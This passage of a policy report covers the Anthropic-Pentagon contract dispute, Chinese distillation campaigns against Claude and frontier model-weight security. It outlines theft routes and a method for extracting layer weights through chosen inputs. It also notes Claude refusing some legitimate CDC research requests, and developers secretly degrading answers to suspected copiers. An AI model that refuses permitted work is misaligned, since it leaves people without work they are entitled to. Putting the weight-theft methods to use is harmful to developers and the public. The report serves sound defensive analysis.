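Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely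 because the full court has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appears to be pending as of early December 2026.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September it expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. The court record shows only two restrictions left at the end of the talks, so he may have meant terms that the company had already offered to drop.

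### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In principles published in July, OpenAI says its defence contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As written, these limits are at least as strict as those Anthropic asked for.

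Those limits seem to conflict with Hegseth's order that every AI contract must allow any lawful use. Perhaps OpenAI's clauses forbid only what the law or Pentagon policy already forbids. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance, for instance, would not constrain the Pentagon, because its own lawyers would decide what counts as unlawful. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and some of the public messaging about them "straight up lies". He later apologised for the memo, which he had written within hours of the blacklisting. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell whether he was right about the safeguards.

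Less is known about Google and xAI. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from both companies, and from six other technology companies, on its classified systems. Google and xAI presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth had made it compulsory. He also told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Neither company's contract wording appears to be public, so either may have privately obtained softer terms.

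### What a developer can try

Of the limits a developer can place on a government, a usage policy takes the least effort to set and is the easiest to ignore. The California court called Claude Gov's usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and can't see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or the customer.

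A negotiated contract clause is firmer, since a breach gives the developer grounds to end the deal or sue. But the same secrecy makes a breach hard to discover, let alone prove. The wording also matters a great deal. A ban on a named activity can be checked against the facts, but if the clause permits any lawful use, the customer's lawyers are the first to judge what is lawful.

The developer can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests. This doesn't require anyone to monitor use, but the model often can't tell what its work is for. A request to match names with phone locations looks much the same whether the purpose is finding a missing hiker or mass surveillance, and an agency can split a forbidden project into innocent-looking steps, as the Iranian spyware writer did. The model may also refuse legitimate requests. It refused some from the CDC's researchers, and the D.C. Circuit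 then treated the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

The company would see more if its own engineers worked on the deployment. But they would need security clearances, which the government grants and can withdraw, and secrecy rules could stop them from reporting a forbidden use to their managers. Even asking questions can hurt the company, as Anthropic found when an executive's remark to a supplier ended up in Michael's memo.

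If none of this is enough, the developer can refuse to sell. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusal keeps the company out of uses it objects to, but prevents those uses only if competitors also refuse. The Pentagon had lined up eight other companies within ten weeks. Refusal can also take time to have any effect. According to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed.

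Going to court protected Anthropic from the broadest measures within weeks. But its victory in California left the second designation in place, because the government needed only one valid legal basis. The company told the court that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients. It still raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic could evidently afford the fight, but a smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in before the first hearing.

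### What the government can do

The Pentagon's simplest power is to buy from someone else. It can write its terms into every tender and reject any company that objects, and Anthropic never disputed this. An article in Lawfare points out that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers "to break up with a vendor".

A designation does more damage because it also affects the supplier's other customers. Defence contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, though they may use it elsewhere. Even this can be awkward for a firm whose programmers have used Claude throughout a product. Hegseth's original order would have gone much further, forcing contractors to choose between the military and Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures.

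Other departments can also put pressure on a developer. The Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the controls lasted from 12 to 30 June. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out.

Invoking the Defense Production Act would be the government's most drastic step, because it could prevent a developer from refusing to sell. Hegseth never invoked it, so no court has decided whether it can compel a developer to supply a model without usage limits. Forcing a developer to retrain a model to remove its refusals would go further than requiring it to supply an existing one, because its engineers would have to build something new against their will.

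### Who should decide?

The argument for the Pentagon starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and courts can stop unlawful surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. If a handful of companies make the best models and each adds its own rules, they end up making military policy. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to its use creates a risk in battle, whatever its intentions. A commander can't plan around a tool that may stop working because of someone else's rules. The law also already forbids some of the worst uses.

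Anthropic argues that the law was written when surveillance took a lot of labour. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people, most of whom were protected because no one had time to read it all, but a model can. Amodei told the Pentagon, in roughly these words, that AI changes what is possible "in ways existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, the developer knows its model's failures better than the buyer does, and a manufacturer may normally decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

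In October, 17 former national security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, warned the D.C. Circuit that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he issued the formal determination.

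The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. It does little to justify cutting the company off from unrelated customers, a step no commander needed. Anthropic's case is strongest where it declines a whole category of work in advance and weakest where it wanted the Pentagon to call for permission. Its complaint about outdated law is one for Congress, which could write limits on both uses that bind every supplier and agency. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and such a law would leave the decision with elected officials, where the Pentagon says it belongs.

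## Is large-scale copying of a model's outputs a state attack, and what can stop it?

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is common in the AI industry. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it and that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used it to build the open model Olmo 3. The US and Chinese governments are in dispute over Chinese companies that use false accounts to copy American models that the developers have barred them from using.

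### How one model learns from another

A developer starts with a large set of questions in a field where it wants its own model, the "student", to improve. It sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, for instance by running any code the teacher wrote to see whether it works.

The rest becomes training material. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training program adjusts the student's weights to minimize the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over those tokens, which makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

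Copying can involve only a few thousand of a model's answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times.

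Copiers especially want the chain of thought, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the answer. Many American developers hide this working for that reason. The teacher model can also clean up training data or grade the student's attempts at hard problems. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), those grades determine what the student learns.

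### Copying through false accounts

Anthropic made the best-known accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

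The companies got access through resellers that run large pools of accounts and replace each account as soon as Anthropic bans it. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A programmer using an AI coding tool can send that many requests in a few days, so a per-account cap low enough to stop the copiers would also block many paying customers. In September, Anthropic published enough detail to make a similar calculation for four later campaigns.

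| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), one operation over 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one operation over 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

Alibaba's accounts averaged a request every 100 seconds, day and night, which is conspicuous, while Moonshot's averaged six a day, fewer than many people send in a morning. Some accounts were surely much busier than others, but a developer that looks at one account at a time will miss much of the copying. Comparing accounts can reveal the same prompt, slightly varied, arriving tens of thousands of times, or hundreds of accounts that share a payment method and are active at the same hours.

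Anthropic attributed the February campaigns partly through data attached to the requests. Some of it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to individual researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This is good evidence if Anthropic describes it correctly, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in making these accusations, since it competes with the three firms and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

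By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. It also described methods that don't require the copier to write any questions. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the replies for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax apparently set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

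### What the American agencies showed

Three US agencies backed these accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, but the advisory gives outsiders little to check. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. For the individual companies, they list American models copied, skills targeted and rough dates, but they don't support these lists with request logs or numbers of accounts. Their only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the company's training costs.

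Some entries in the agencies' lists of copied models are questionable. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the first release of R1 cannot have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, though the agencies may mean later versions. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which Moonshot would not need deception to copy.

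The advisory gives little support for two of its broadest claims. The agencies cite no source for saying that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. They also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much their models gained from it. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from Chinese state media, overstates the problem when it says the advisory "provided no evidence", because the advisory names models and dates that a company could dispute in detail. The agencies may also hold intelligence they can't publish.

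### Did the Chinese state do it?

American accounts of the copying have not always distinguished Chinese companies from the Chinese state. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, complained about the campaigns in a memo in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the culprits as "China-backed actors", but the memo's wording, as Lawfare quotes it, is "foreign entities, principally based in China", which leaves open who backed them.

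The Chinese government probably knew about the copying, at least in 2026. Anthropic's accusation made the news in February, and in July US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The Reuters investigation, which covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry. It found no government document telling companies to distil American models. Chinese developers have recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which suggests that they weren't acting on the ministry's orders.

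Two other observations are weak evidence of state involvement. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found Chinese papers on distilling models without detection, many of them by researchers with ties to the army or the defence industry. The papers show military interest in the technique but don't connect the army to the companies' campaigns. CNAS considers the companies' methods "possibly coordinated" because they are so alike. Shared suppliers would explain the similarity just as well, and Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

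The strongest evidence against state direction comes from Anthropic's cases. Moonshot secretly passed customer requests to Claude, including one from a user with probable army links who wanted analysis of footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek passed on the work of engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police. An intelligence service running these operations would be unlikely to send its own side's surveillance data to an American company.

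On this evidence, these are commercial campaigns rather than state attacks. The Chinese government knows of the accusations, promotes the general technique and has done nothing visible to stop the campaigns. Its security services may well benefit, since they already use DeepSeek's models, but that does not show they directed the copying. Proof that officials ordered or paid for it would change this judgement.

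### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

Whether the copying counts as theft is a separate dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the question as "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". The answer matters in practice because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", CNN reported.

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory the next day, and The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the statement in full. The ministry calls distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It says American companies themselves "extensively distill Chinese models". It objects that security agencies are protecting private business interests, and it calls the regional bans in American user agreements unfair. It promises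 countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private at the Chengdu meetings, where they said they were open to acting against genuine theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

The ministry is right that Western developers learn from Chinese models too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes a Western model called Inkling that drew on Moonshot's Kimi. American developers also trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so their objections to copying can sound selective. But the double standard is smaller than the ministry suggests, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

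All the copying that Anthropic describes breaches its terms. It is fair to call it "fraud" where resellers opened accounts with stolen credit cards or false identities, and industry practice doesn't excuse that. "Theft" fits less well, because the developer still has its model and sells the visible answers to anyone who pays, which makes them hard to call trade secrets. It would have a stronger case over the hidden chain of thought, which it tries to keep secret and which some copiers extracted from Claude with deceptive prompts.

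### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

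Independent researchers mostly take a position between these views. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. From a handful of published cases, it guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Olmo 3, for example, beat comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch AI calls its evidence "patchy". It also expects copied skills to be narrower than they look on tests, and says a developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

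The effect must also differ a great deal between companies. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimates that the 16 million exchanges of February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of that far exceeds the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of R1's training. But DeepSeek made under 1 per cent of the exchanges, which at the same rate is only about 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a "negligible impact" on its next model and saw much broader use by the other two companies. That judgement may be out of date, since Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in just 14 days of July.

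Nobody outside the companies can directly measure the effect of copying. CNAS explains that researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data they don't have. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, but this may be because those skills are easier to copy or because Chinese developers concentrate on what sells.

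The gap has been fairly stable. Epoch AI finds Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Kyle Chan of Brookings, another Washington think tank, concludes that the campaigns are serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, and cites the original research Chinese laboratories publish. That seems right, so the agencies' phrase "critical core" looks overstated. Still, needing several times less compute is a large benefit for companies that can't buy enough chips.

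### What each defence costs

The agencies and the developers recommend several defences together, because each has a gap or hurts someone who did nothing wrong.

Identity checks, which Anthropic already uses on suspicious accounts, make fake accounts more expensive. But a reseller with stolen identities may pass the checks, and honest customers have to give personal documents to a company that could lose them.

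Large-scale copying can be detected by looking for behaviour that no single person would show. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies' warning signs include continuous use and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. A business that runs automated jobs overnight looks much the same, so these signs are better grounds for investigating an account than for banning it.

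Hiding a model's reasoning makes its outputs less useful to copiers. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and with its Fable 5.1 model Anthropic stopped new programming accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to expose the full reasoning. Honest users can no longer follow how the model reached an answer either, and may find it harder to spot mistakes.

The most troubling recommendation is to give suspected copiers altered or weaker answers without telling them. Developers could vary the style, make the reasoning shallower or switch the customer to a lesser model. Copiers respond to a ban by opening a new account. Altering the answers can work better because a copier who doesn't notice may train on poor data for weeks.

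It also punishes people who can't know that they are under suspicion. Suppose a developer has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 copiers and 10,000 honest customers, so nearly a third of those getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong. Even a correctly flagged account can serve innocent people, since resellers mix copying with ordinary requests and Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi. The agencies do advise developers to disclose such changes to safety researchers and outside evaluators, who might otherwise publish false results about the model. Ordinary customers deserve similar care. At the least, a developer should never give deliberately wrong answers on suspicion alone, and should offer suspects a way to clear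 themselves.

Sharing data can help companies detect copying that is spread across several providers. A copier can send some requests to OpenAI directly and others through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, so each company sees only a fragment. But Amazon promises customers that it won't show their inputs and outputs to the model's developer, and many businesses choose it for that reason. Companies can reduce the conflict with such promises by exchanging server addresses, request volumes and timing instead of conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate in this way, which Bloomberg, as quoted by Fudan University in Shanghai, called a "rare collaboration". The White House also plans to share what the government knows, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

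### Are the defences working?

Safeguards seem able to stop the copying of a particular model, but the copier can then turn to another company's model, just as banned spies can move to another provider. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then moved to an older Claude model and to a competitor's, which its staff considered less well protected.

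In November, Zhipu missed its planned release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that one unnamed person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and very large models often run late for other reasons. New American limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres, in force since 19 November, will make it harder to separate the causes of any further delay. Chan told Lin that the defences should first set back the updates between flagship models, which depend more on refining an existing model than on computing power.

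Limiting the strongest models to vetted users may also keep copiers out. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but it loses most of their potential customers by restricting them. American companies also cannot stop Chinese developers from learning from one another's open-weight models, including whatever those models have already learned from Claude or GPT.

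## Could a state steal a frontier model, and how well are the weights protected?

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running a stolen model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's weights, but the few outside estimates of developers' security mostly rate it too weak to stop a determined intelligence service.

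### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study, including 14 people from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind them. It then based the five security levels on what a developer would need to stop each kind of attack.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
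|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

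The first two levels are mostly ordinary company security, such as updating software promptly, multi-factor logins and encrypted storage. At SL3, staff work with the weights through interfaces that make copying hard, and the company watches for disloyal employees. SL4 adds computers that run only approved programs and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires the developer to disconnect its most sensitive networks from the outside world.

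RAND also words its definition more cautiously for the highest security level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, quotes RAND as saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading cyber powers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority ones. SL4 is meant for a state's everyday espionage. If a government makes stealing one particular model a top priority, the developer needs SL5, and even that might fail.

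The study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Its lead author, Nevo, arranges them in nine groups in a 2025 essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Attackers can exploit unknown software flaws, steal passwords, tamper with equipment before delivery or pick up the electromagnetic signals that computers leak. They can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get their own candidate hired. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover.

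RAND listed an attack route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the route likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. Its scores for how easily each attacker could use each route are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. A security level is therefore an informed judgement about which attacks would fail. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the firm's chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. This raises the same conflict of interest as Irregular's work with Gekker and colleagues.

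### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies of the weights, because each copy is another place to steal them from. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* in May that researchers at some developers still had weights on their laptops. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works out how developers could reach the top security level.

RAND points out that few jobs require free access to read all of a model's weights. A programmer testing a product, for example, needs only the model's answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few guarded servers and let staff send requests through an interface that returns only results. Researchers who retrain a model or study its internal workings need deeper access, so these restrictions inconvenience them most.

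The developer also has to know which of its models are dangerous. Companies keep unreleased internal versions, including "helpful-only" models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests. A thief who took one of these wouldn't need to remove the safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies list all their internal models and protect the riskiest ones against at least OC4 attackers. This would cost less than protecting every model that well. It would fail if a company never tested a dangerous internal version, and according to the essay, some may go untested because nobody plans to release them.

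### Confidential computing and secure weight modules

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip must decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing protects the weights during use by processing them in a part of the chip that the rest of the computer can't read.

In outline, the manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it records which software has loaded and signs the record with its key, a step called remote attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and the software, and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both pass. The chip keeps the host (the ordinary computer it is plugged into) out of its memory, decrypts the weights, runs the model, and encrypts the results before passing them to the host. A hacker who controls the host should therefore see only encrypted data.

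Today's chips fall short of this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the computer's main processor for part of their security, so they aren't secure on their own. Chipmakers also don't design these security features to stop physical attacks on the hardware, which a state's agents in a data centre might attempt.

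Attackers can also steal weights by combining operations that are harmless on their own. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a grid of weights. If someone who controls the host feeds it an input that is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is one column of that grid. Repeating this for every column reveals the whole layer. The chip could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order. Developers could also merge many small steps into one checked program that never exposes the intermediate results, though that makes their software harder to write.

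A secure weight module would protect against the physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues want engineers to design tamper-resistant hardware that guards the weights against theft and misuse. Such a module could hold the weights and the processor in one sealed unit, output only the model's answers, and erase its keys if someone opened it. It is still a proposal. Engineers must design security features into a chip before manufacturing starts, so buyers who want them in 2029 have to persuade chipmakers years earlier.

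### A cap on outgoing data

A model's weights are large and most of its answers are small, so a developer can cap how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up S bytes and C bytes can leave each day, stealing them over the network takes at least S/C days. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes). With a cap of 1 gigabyte (10⁹ bytes) a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days, even if nobody noticed the theft.

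If Chinese models stay only about four months behind in cyber skills, as CAISI estimated, a theft that takes longer than that would gain China little in that field. Capping outgoing data at about 8 gigabytes a day would be enough to make the theft take that long.

A thief could cut the wait to 500 days by storing each weight in half a byte, though this would lower the model's quality somewhat. If three sites each hold a copy and each has its own cap, he could instead take a third of the weights from each and finish in 333 days. The developer therefore has to consider all its sites together when setting the caps.

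The cap also restricts honest use. A gigabyte holds roughly 200 million tokens of text, enough for a research department but far too little for a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues say the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest saving space by removing the model's reasoning or summarising results first. In 2025, Thiergart considered it an open question whether a developer could still serve customers at SL5.

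The limit also has to be enforced in hardware, because a hacker who takes over the network could change a software setting. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a limit enforced by the network. The essay counts this as progress towards SL4 but says it falls short of SL4's hardware requirement.

Several routes remain open even with a perfect cap:

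- **Portable drives.** An insider could carry a terabyte out of the building in his pocket. The SL5 Standard itself sends large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, so someone would have good reason to be carrying them.
- **Other copies and tampered equipment.** The cap protects only the systems behind it. A forgotten backup elsewhere has no such protection, and neither does data that leaks as radio signals.
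- **Small secrets.** At 1 gigabyte a day, 10 kilobytes of code can leave in under a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that someone can pass on some research methods in a brief conversation, or learn them from a glimpse of a screen.
- **The answers themselves.** The cap does nothing to stop distillation.

The cap is still unusually valuable against network theft, because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the intruder.

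### Controls on insiders

Many of the remaining routes involve people with authorized access. The usual precaution is to require two people for any sensitive operation. The developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can unlock the weights alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit both people, or recruit one and trick the other.

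Thiergart and colleagues sort a company's jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company also interviews employees at the top two levels and people who know them. Staff at the third level and above report foreign contacts. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the bottom level and every 13 months at the top.

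But a private company can't search intelligence files for a recruit's links to a foreign service, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can watch its employees. Thiergart adds that many of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that strict secrecy between teams would slow research too much. Her objections are reasonable, but they mean companies would have to accept more risk from insiders than an intelligence agency would.

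### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology. Its mission, according to the institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to make sure American developers could adopt SL5 if they chose to. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Contributors included OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, though contributing did not commit them or their companies to anything.

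The standard has 43 controls in 10 families, all drawn from catalogues that American agencies already use. Eleven controls cover systems and communications, nine cover the supply chain, and the rest range from access rights to staff vetting. Ten of the 43 do little more than direct companies to follow existing government guidance on supply chains. The most original controls are for the AI chips and the areas where the weights are kept.

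The draft leaves out many ordinary security measures because it starts with those that take longest. A company can change a password rule quickly, but it can't easily shield a finished data centre or add a security feature to a chip it has already bought, and vetting a few hundred people takes time. The task force wants these slower measures ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then switch to SL5 within six months. Until then, research could continue much as before.

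At SL5, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the internet. People could use the network only from inside a "Red Zone", an area built to the same standards as rooms for top-secret intelligence. Red Zones would have unbroken walls, almost no windows, no wireless devices and double doors that control entry. Links between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

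The protected models are held in "Weight Enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave is in a single building, has its own cap on outgoing data and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Its racks stand in metal enclosures that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the network, where researchers can test code more freely.

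These rules could force developers to change how they train models. Developers increasingly spread large training runs over several sites that constantly exchange updates, which may be impossible if large transfers have to be carried on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites might exchange updates once a day. They also admit that nobody can yet reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks, a weakness that matters more for sabotage than for theft.

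Thiergart and colleagues see the clearest need for government help in vetting staff. Companies may need classified contracts, access to official information or new legal powers to check their staff well enough. They might also want encryption devices and chip factories that the government certifies for its own contractors. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies that its buildings comply, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives any real assurance. It probably gives little, since a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to approve its own buildings.

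Nevo is more doubtful that companies could manage on their own. He wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and that a secure facility was unlikely to be built without government support. He estimated that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The schedule may also be too slow, since the most dangerous period could begin before the task force's deadline. The standard is mainly for developers close to automating AI research, because their models would then be most worth stealing. It notes that OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after that kind of automation.

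### What the known cases show

Most public cases involve simpler failures than those SL5 is designed for. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he pasted confidential material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. Thiergart puts the total at more than 500 documents.

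Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and the systems that run them, but no model weights. His offence required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that China sent him. The case shows how little skill an insider needs. Ding didn't have to break in, and files of that size would fit easily under a daily data cap.

Weights have leaked too, apparently without a state's involvement. In 2024 RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, of one of the best models of its time leaking permanently. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with outside researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed a leak, which it blamed on an employee of an early customer. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, which is a strong argument for limiting the number of copies.

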